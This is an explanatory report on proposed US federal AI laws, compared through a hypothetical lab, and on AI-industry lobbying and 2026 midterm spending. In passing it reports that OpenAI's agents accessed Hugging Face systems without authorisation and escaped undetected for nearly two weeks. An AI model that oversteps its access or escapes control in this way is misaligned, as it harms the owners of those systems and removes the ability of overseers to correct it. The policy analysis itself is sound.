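By early December 2026, Washington had responded to the warnings with one voluntary agreement and no law. Proposals in Congress ranged from a new investigating committee to prison terms for building superintelligence. They are easiest to compare by what each would require of a single company. A hypothetical lab called Acme has earned $12 billion and spent $15 billion on AI over the past three years. It is about to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ computing operations, five times the threshold in Biden's cancelled order, and hopes to release it in the summer of 2027.

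### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September is the lightest of the measures and the only one in effect. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and with OpenAI's president, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The companies made four commitments:

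- to set up "robust internal controls" over their models;
- to have an independent outside auditor assess whether the controls work;
- to give a committee of the company's board the job of evaluating the auditors' reports;
- to work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026).

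The last commitment closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI or lets anyone outside the company stop a release.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means it carries no legal penalty. He expected the signatories to police each other because "their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The Associated Press noted that the companies already did some of what the accord asks or had promised to. But the accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, which is more than Trump had conceded in his posts.

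He also promised a board of about 10 people to oversee the whole enterprise. The closest equivalent is the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force whose name follows Trump's instruction that agencies stop saying "artificial intelligence". *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence would lead it and that Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would join. The force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). These officials answer to the president, so the force is not an independent check on how he runs the accord.

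The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed. By 31 December, each company will form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The deadlines make failure easier to see, since anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

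If Acme signed, it would choose its own auditor and write its own standards. It could still release the model in the summer even if the auditor found a serious fault.

In his June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, Trump asked for a month of government access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

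### A committee with subpoenas

In September, Ruben Gallego, the Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee that could force Acme to hand over internal test results and make its executives testify under oath, though it would put no safety duties on the company. If Acme refused to cooperate, the chamber could hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to Trump, would decide whether to prosecute.

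Either chamber can create such a committee by passing a resolution, without the president's signature. Gallego's committee remains a proposal. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Ted Lieu, the California Democrat, had privately pitched a House version to his party's leaders. He wanted them to set it up if they won the House, and they have since won it.

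### The kill switch

A bill from Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require AI companies to build into their models a kill switch that a person can activate. A company could then release its model without anyone's permission. Solender's reports on the bill mention no penalty.

This kind of switch is fairly simple while the model runs only on Acme's own computers, because staff can cut it off from them. It is much less effective if customers have downloaded the model or the model has copied itself elsewhere. Someone also has to notice the trouble in time. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, states that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had got out in July. A kill switch of any design would have been of little use during that time.

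### The Thune–Klobuchar plan

The plan with the most powerful backers came from Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They wanted companies to test for and report catastrophic risks, which Cruz described as "involving biological or nuclear threats". That description is narrower than the insiders' warnings because it leaves out loss of control over AI.

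Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to a deal in July. Disagreements with Anthropic then put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which relayed reporting by Punchbowl. Anthropic wanted the law to require public disclosure of risks, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department continuing power to use injunctions (orders to stop an activity). On 30 July, Klobuchar nevertheless said that she and Thune would advance the bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*).

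Coxon's post revived the effort. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited sources who thought it was the only bill with a chance before 2027 and expected it within a week or so. The sponsors had still not published a draft, although labs and campaign groups were already commenting on one. Then Democrats and safety groups objected that the talks could leave the industry to regulate itself, and the House left for a six-week recess. Congress has not passed the plan.

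The senators agreed on the principle of testing. Acme would have to test its model and report the results to someone. The known disputes over enforcement held up the deal, namely whether the public would see the results and whether the Commerce Department could stop the model's release.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, answered those questions in more detail in their FRONTIER Act, which they developed from the catastrophic-risk part of the long draft they had released in June. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called that draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

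The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Most of the duties depend on a developer's size over the previous three years:

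- A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, beyond the fee.
- A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. A verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department also judges whether its safeguards are adequate. The department must revoke the licence of a verifier that loses its independence from the AI industry.

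Acme is a very large developer, so both sets of duties would apply. The verifier would assess whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This is similar to the calculation in the previous section and also relies on rough guesses.

Two details weaken the bill. Developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their plans, so even if Congress passed the bill in January, Acme could release its model in the summer of 2027 before it had to publish its plans. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if more efficient training brought dangerous models below the threshold, only Congress could bring them back under the law.

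### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the government do the testing itself. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned.

The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Acme would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes classified tests, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and third-party assessments. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

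Reason (2025) reported that Dean Ball, then at a think tank and now at OpenAI, called this "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". That overstates the bill, which requires Acme to cooperate with the programme before release but doesn't require its model to pass a test. Ball's objection is stronger if officials are slow, because every request for more information could delay the release. But Acme earns about $11 million a day, so it might pay the minimum fine for a few weeks to beat a competitor to market.

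The sponsors took the insiders' main fear seriously. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI could escape human control or "pose existential threats to humanity", according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. Officials would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system.

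Because testing before release can miss dangers that appear only in use, Daniel Ho of Stanford urged lawmakers to add reporting of incidents after release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* found that the bill provides for annual updates to Congress but not for a standing system for reporting incidents.

In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the bill. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", they wrote in a letter that Solender obtained. Congress has not passed it.

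### The ban on superintelligence

On 23 September, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the strictest proposal. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

The pause would have no fixed end date and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit a plan before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company by law. Acme would have to stop before its training run began. Later, officials might approve its plan, order it to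 remove dangerous abilities, or supervise the destruction of the model.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out actions that disempower humanity. The first criterion is much broader than the usual definition, because a system that only equalled people at many tasks would meet it.

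The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists three:

- the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- the ability to deceive humans;
- the ability to modify its own functions.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. This is a serious drafting problem because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie, so a literal reading would ban products that millions of people use. Casar, however, said the bill would not pause all AI. The sponsors could narrow the list, for example to systems that deceive their own operators, but that would not satisfy people who object to any pause.

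Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same danger, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". The Republican Congress has not passed the bill.

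### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Sponsors | What Acme would have to do | What happens if it refuses | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Trump and six companies | Set up controls, an auditor and a board committee, if it signs | Nothing in law | In effect; first deadlines on 31 December |
| Select committee | Gallego (D); Lieu (D) has pitched a House version | Answer subpoenas | Contempt of Congress | Proposal |
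| Kill switch | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Build in a means of shutting the model down | No penalty reported | Not law |
| Thune–Klobuchar plan | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Test for catastrophic risks and report them | In dispute | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Publish a safety plan; accept yearly audits and a licensed verifier | Auditors and verifiers would report it | Not law |
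| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Give the government its code, data and weights before release | At least $1 million a day | Not law |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Stop, wait for rules, then seek approval | Dissolution; up to 20 years in prison for individuals | Not law |

Every plan less strict than a pause has sponsors from both parties, except the accord and the select committee. The pause, the strictest plan, has no Republican sponsors.

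### What a bill has to survive

Most bills never leave committee. The Senate sent the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to its Commerce Committee, where Cruz, as chair, largely decided which bills got a vote. He doubted the case for regulation and was negotiating a competing plan. The Sanders–Casar bill would be even harder to move, because its new department, criminal penalties and export controls fall to different committees. In the House, 218 members can sign a petition to force a bill out of committee, but members of the majority rarely defy their leaders this way.

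A bill usually needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate in the Senate. Republicans avoided this in 2025 by putting their ban on state AI laws in a budget bill, but a requirement to test models has too little to do with the budget to pass that way. The House and Senate must pass identical text before a bill goes to the president. If he vetoes it, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

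Leaders can improve a bill's chances by attaching it to one the president badly wants, such as the annual defence bill. House Republicans tried this with preemption in 2025 but failed, even with Trump's support.

The bills also face a deadline, because any that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it will have to go through the whole legislative process again.

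### The new Congress

From January, Democrats will chair the committees in both chambers and decide which bills come to a vote. By custom, the chair goes to the majority's senior member on the committee. Maria Cantwell, who led the fight against the ban on state AI laws, would therefore replace Cruz at Senate Commerce, and Zoe Lofgren would be in line for the House Science Committee. Lofgren opposed California's SB 1047, so a Democratic chair will not always favour strict regulation.

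The majority matters most for investigations, because a committee chair can hold hearings and subpoena the labs whether or not Trump approves. House Democrats could also create Lieu's select committee without Republican votes. In September their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not decided whether to do so.

Legislation will still need Republican support, because Republicans can block most bills in the Senate and Trump can veto any that pass. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, but they would gain little from it while he is president. The bills with Republican sponsors therefore have a better chance than the ban, though Republicans may demand in return that federal law preempt state laws.

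Trump's appointees would also carry out any law that passed before January 2029. The FRONTIER Act depends on a Commerce Department official to write the rules and license the verifiers. The department already has an AI safety centre, which is meant to be independent. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Democrats who distrust the administration may want to give auditors and courts more of the work.

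Democratic leaders have been more willing to promise action than to endorse a particular bill. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has been more specific than Jeffries. According to Gold, Khanna proposed certifying new models, making companies liable for harm, adding criminal penalties and creating a federal agency. His proposal would be stricter than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but it does not include a ban.

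Casar now prioritizes the narrower ban on recursive self-improvement that Reason reported in November. His original bill prohibits a level of ability, which is hard to define, while the narrower one would prohibit using AI to build better AI. Acme could train its planned model but could not have it design the next one. AI already writes most of the code at major labs, so it is hard to decide how much help is too much. Amodei also wants "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, so Casar has moved closer to what at least one lab's chief executive says he would accept.

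Democrats could also base a law on the accord, which refers to the possibility that its commitments might become law. Trump would find it awkward to veto four commitments he has signed, although he told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The law would require Acme to hire an auditor, as it has promised to do. Acme could still release its model against the auditor's advice unless Congress added a power to block unsafe models.

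## How do AI companies and their critics lobby, and what has their money achieved?

AI companies pay to influence the laws they would have to obey, and so do people who want stricter ones. They hire lobbyists, court the president, buy election advertising and give to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. The AI industry is divided over regulation. In the 2026 elections, groups seeking stronger rules outspent groups seeking lighter ones, and people who build or finance AI supplied much of the money on both sides.

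### Registered lobbying

Federal law requires companies that employ lobbyists to report every quarter how much they spent on lobbying, which bills they lobbied on, and which agencies they lobbied. They don't have to report which side they took.

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group POGO, puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The latest figures for individual labs cover the first half of the year. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, gives about $6.5 million for Google, $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI.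 Anthropic had nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI had nearly doubled its spending, while Google spent about as much as in earlier years.

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in three months, more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in six. But Meta also lobbies on children's safety, competition and advertising, and companies don't have to break down their spending by subject, so outsiders can't tell how much of that money went to lobbying on AI.

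The published figures for Nvidia conflict. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter and that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia. POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for all three companies in that quarter, which would leave $2.9 million for Nvidia. If Anthropic spent more than that, OpenAI spent almost nothing. Payments to outside lobbying firms may be counted differently in the two sources, but both show spending rising fast.

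### Access to the president

Meta, Google and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and Altman gave $1 million of his own money. Later that year OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main group supporting Trump. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the industry's spending on Trump, which began in late 2024, brought clear "returns" in policy influence.

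AI executives have access to Trump. In September 2026 alone, he met Altman in Dallas, telephoned Huang and hosted the heads of the labs at the White House. It is harder to show that their money changed his policy. In December 2023, about a year before the spending began, he promised to cancel Biden's AI order. Donations may have helped bring about his later order against state AI laws, in December 2025, but Sacks and Cruz also wanted preemption. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, relies more on the sequence of events than on evidence of what Trump would have done without the donations.

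### Super PACs and nonprofits

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Nonprofits known as 501(c)(4)s, after a section of the tax code, may also spend some of their money on elections and generally don't have to name their donors. If such a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public sees the nonprofit's name but may never learn who supplied the money. Critics call this "dark money". The Brennan Center, which studies election law, found that nonprofits and shell companies with undisclosed donors spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in 2024.

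The two largest AI networks each include super PACs and a nonprofit of this kind. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the network that favours stronger rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the network from using its donations on elections. The money can still indirectly support election spending, because the nonprofit can use it for issue campaigns and move other donations into elections. The forum post *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* pointed out that the network had not disclosed who was funding its super PACs' early spending.

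The other network, Leading the Future, has also drawn complaints about secrecy. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's investigation, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules.

### What the labs say and what they support

A company's position on a particular bill is better evidence of what it wants than its chief executive's essays. Two California bills by Scott Wiener provide such evidence. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic harm from AI, in 2024. In September 2025 he signed the milder SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

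| Company | Public position | Bills and lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slow down; test models, with a power to block unsafe ones | Found that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, after amendments; endorsed SB 53; opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws |
| OpenAI | Licences in 2023; pacing in 2026 | Opposed SB 1047; asked the White House in 2025 for relief from state laws; backs the Senate Commerce talks |
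| Google | Hassabis agrees with the direction of Amodei's plan but not yet the details | Opposed SB 1047; asked the White House in 2025 to preempt state laws on frontier models |
| Meta | Zuckerberg has acknowledged new safety concerns since 2025 | Opposed SB 1047; funds its own super PACs for state elections |
| xAI | Musk wrote that "Dario is right" | Musk supported SB 1047; the company sued to block Colorado's AI law |
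| Nvidia | Huang says doomsday talk does harm | Opposed a 2025 bill to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips |

Anthropic's record matches its public statements best, though not perfectly. In July 2026 it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing injunction power, but in September it asked for a power to block unsafe models. Anthropic may have changed its mind over the summer, or it may accept a narrow power to stop a release but not a broad power over the company.

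OpenAI's positions are harder to reconcile. Altman told senators in 2023 that the government might license powerful models, but a year later his company opposed a state bill that required much less than a licence. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier safety. That principle is consistent, but it leaves companies with few duties while Congress passes nothing. OpenAI's support for the Senate Commerce talks, which Gold and Wu reported, fits the same principle.

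### The industry's network

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light-touch regulation and a single federal law that would preempt state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Gage lists another $25 million from the Brockmans. By April 2026, the network had announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

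The network's founders copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones, and they share a strategist with it. According to Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of a spending tracker by the writer Molly White, Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. Its nonprofit is Build American AI. By July its super PACs had spent $7.2 million supporting Democrats, $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $8 million opposing Democrats. All the opposition spending was against Democrats mainly because the network's biggest target was a New York Democrat.

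The Brockmans donated to Leading the Future as individuals, though journalists often call the group "OpenAI-backed". Brockman's role at OpenAI makes the connection newsworthy, but his donations don't establish the company's position on a bill, and some OpenAI employees gave to the other side through a group called Dream NYC. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors. That total includes personal donations from people such as Altman and Brockman, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI itself gave. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

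### Networks that want stronger rules

Public First set out to counter Leading the Future. The network wants binding rules for frontier labs and tries to build support for them in both parties. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. Anthropic has donated to the network's nonprofit. Anthropic researchers have donated to its super PACs, and Amodei has given them $1 million. Critics suspect that Anthropic is using the network to promote rules that suit its own business, a version of the regulatory-capture argument.

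Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funds an allied super PAC called You Can Push Back.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together attack candidates more than they support them. Guardrails Alliance is backed by AI workers and two teachers' unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. It says it aims to make AI money "politically toxic". Tomorrow Together relies on Democratic donors. Its leaders are Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. Gage classes both groups as AI Populists.

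These two groups mentioned AI in their advertisements, but the larger networks mostly didn't. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that Leading the Future and Public First had spent more than $50 million on television and digital advertising in nearly 50 races, and that these advertisements largely avoided AI. Even if such advertising changes votes, we can learn little from it about what those voters think of AI.

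Super PACs that support stronger AI rules had spent $44.4 million on elections by 6 November, compared with $27.9 million by those that oppose them, according to Gage's figures. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". But the opponents of stronger rules could have spent more, because Leading the Future, a super PAC on their side, chose to keep more than $20 million in the bank.

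### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first big target.

Sledge counted $21.3 million in spending for and against Bores by the two main networks, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent in all the year's primaries. Stan (2026) gives slightly higher figures in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*: more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First for him. Some of the opposing advertisements attacked his past work at Palantir, a data company that supplies immigration authorities, and had nothing to do with AI safety.

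Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman. Leading the Future could claim that it had punished a legislator who wrote AI regulation, as its founders had planned. But Bores's side had spent nearly twice as much as his opponents and still lost, and the network had not gained an ally, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher also had the advantage of having worked for Jerry Nadler, who was giving up the seat. Nobody can tell from one race whether Bores would have won without the attacks, or lost by more without the $15 million spent to support him.

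Bores told *The Intercept* that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He lost his race, so he has reason to think so, but the networks did become more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He suggests that the fight in New York led the industry to avoid public attention. The unpopularity of data centres is another likely reason, and the two are hard to separate.

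### Why the published totals differ

Newspapers published totals for the election that ranged from $72.3 million to $250 million. Most of the difference comes from what each one counts.

The lowest total comes from Gage, who used Transformer's tracker to count independent spending, which is money that AI-focused super PACs spent for or against federal candidates without coordinating with them. The tracker's software collects new FEC filings every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. White's tracker shows $79 million of the same kind of spending across 68 House and Senate seats. The totals probably differ by $7 million because the two trackers classify different committees as AI groups.

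*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the highest total, $250 million for crypto and AI super PACs together. White attributes $170 million of that to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI, matching her other figure for AI.

Bloomberg's total of $110 million is higher than both trackers' counts, so it must include money that they leave out. The similar figure of $112 million from election night (White, in *Election results*) is a separate count that covers crypto and AI together, and only in general-election races.

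| Published total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Independent spending by AI super PACs to 6 November, in Transformer's tracker |
| $79 million | The same kind of spending, in White's tracker |
| $112 million | Crypto and AI super PAC spending on general elections only |
| More than $140 million | Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April |
| More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits |
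| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PAC spending on primaries and general elections |

The AI totals leave out Elon Musk's general political giving. Curi reports that he gave more than $400 million, by far the most of any donor. Musk owns a frontier lab through SpaceX, but he was funding a much broader Republican campaign, and counting all of it as AI lobbying would obscure the other AI spending.

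Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* found that outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races. AI super PACs' $79 million was only about 2% of that.

### The midterm results

Democrats won the midterms by a wide margin. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. The table leaves out Leading the Future's victories in safe seats.

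| Group | Candidates who won | Candidates who lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (backed) | Moskowitz (D, Florida) | Graham (R, South Carolina), Flint (R, Montana), Buckhout (R, North Carolina) |
| Alliance for a Better Future (backed) | None of those below | Collins (R, Maine), Rogers (R, Michigan), Hinson (R, Iowa), Marshall (R, Kansas) |
| Public First (backed) | Rutinel (D, Colorado), Poindexter (D, Ohio), Brooks (D, Pennsylvania), Wiener (D, California), Ricketts (R, Nebraska) | De La Cruz and Mealer (R, Texas), Marques (R, Alabama), Singer (R, Florida) |
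| Tomorrow Together (opposed) | None | Husted, Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden, Bresnahan (all R) |
| Guardrails Alliance (opposed) | None | Husted, Flint, Feely, Buckhout (all R), Gomez (D, California) |

Leading the Future made its largest general-election bet on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Estimates of its spending on her range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, partly because some include her primary runoff. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". In all, the network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Gage reports that it lost all three competitive races it picked, but counting Laurie Buckhout's race among them is debatable. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) records the network's $509,000 for Buckhout as primary spending, and she won her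 primary before losing in November.

Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group allied with Leading the Future, did no better. It spent about $1 million supporting Mike Rogers in Michigan, although Rogers had called in September for a slowdown. His opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted to ban superintelligence, so the group may have preferred the less strict candidate.

**Public First's** results show the effect of party most clearly, because the network backed candidates from both parties with the same aim. In the table, all four Democrats it backed won, and four of the five Republicans it backed lost.

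**Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together** claimed that all eleven of their targets were defeated. That total counts Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so they had ten different targets. Two of the ten, Buckhout and Aaron Flint, were also on Leading the Future's list of losses, so their defeats count as successes for one side and failures for the other.

Across the three groups that backed candidates, all five Democrats in the table won and eleven of the twelve Republicans lost. A candidate's party predicted the results better than the source of the money did. In Florida's 25th District, the two main networks went against their usual partisan reputations. Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First backed his Republican opponent.

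### Why a win rate misleads

A group can build an impressive record by backing candidates who would win anyway. As a hypothetical example, suppose one group backs 90 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 10 who each have a 50% chance, and its money doesn't change those chances. A second group backs 20 underdogs and raises each one's chance from 30% to 40%.

| | Races | Expected wins without the money | Expected wins with it | Win rate | Seats gained |
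|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs favourites | 100 | 93 | 93 | 93% | 0 |
| Backs underdogs | 20 | 6 | 8 | 40% | 2 |

The group with the worse record is the only one that affected Congress.

Fairshake's spokesman claimed success in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the money it spent had backed losing candidates.

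A low win rate can mislead too, because donors often spend most on candidates in trouble. The political scientist Gary Jacobson showed in 1978 that members of Congress who spent more on re-election tended to do worse. That was because they raised more when they faced a strong challenger. Leading the Future's heavy spending on Graham could likewise reflect how much trouble she was in.

The Democratic wave makes the perfect record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together less remarkable. Nine of their ten targets were Republicans. If each had a 50% chance of losing anyway, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 0.2% of the time. If the wave raised each one's chance of losing to 90%, all nine would lose 39% of the time. A national wave also moves races together, which makes nine losses even more likely. Although it is only one race, the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a sitting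 Democrat in Los Angeles, is better evidence that the groups made a difference, because the wave can't easily explain it.

Experiments give a better idea of what advertising can do. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on whom people choose in general elections. They found that campaigns are more able to persuade voters in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. That fits crypto's record. White found that about $31 million of the $48.5 million it spent on competitive primaries and runoffs backed winners. If AI money can decide who sits in Congress, it will probably do so in primaries. But in the biggest AI primary, Bores's, the side that spent more lost.

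The midterms therefore provide little evidence that AI money wins general elections. Nor do they show that it loses them, because Republicans without AI money were losing as well. Voters could still have punished candidates for taking the money, but detecting that would require comparing candidates of the same party in similar districts, with and without AI backing.

### Influence on the law

Lobbyists can change a law without changing who wins an election. White argues that much of the super PACs' power comes from legislators' fear of them. If so, their clearest effects would be bills that nobody introduced and clauses that sponsors quietly dropped, which election results don't show. After November, legislators have less reason to fear them, although Leading the Future says it is preparing for 2028.

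Some effects of political money are better established than others, and the evidence that donors get more access to officials is strong. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings but told only some of them that the attendees were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when their office had been told. The experiment didn't measure whether the meetings changed anyone's position or vote.

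Lobbying spending is, on average, only weakly linked to what becomes law. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found that the side with more resources won only slightly more often. On most of the issues, policy did not change in four years. The economist Karam Kang found in 2016 that lobbying on energy bills had a very small effect on whether a provision passed, but was still highly profitable on average because a favourable provision could be worth so much. Spending a few million dollars a year on lobbying could likewise be a sensible investment for a frontier AI lab, even if it rarely succeeds.

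Baumgartner's finding also shows why the absence of a federal AI law is poor evidence of the industry's power. Opponents of regulation win when Congress does nothing, which is the usual outcome. Preemption, Leading the Future's main aim, is a fairer test because the industry needs Congress to pass it. It failed in Congress in July 2025, before Leading the Future existed, and again that December, after the network had assembled its $100 million.

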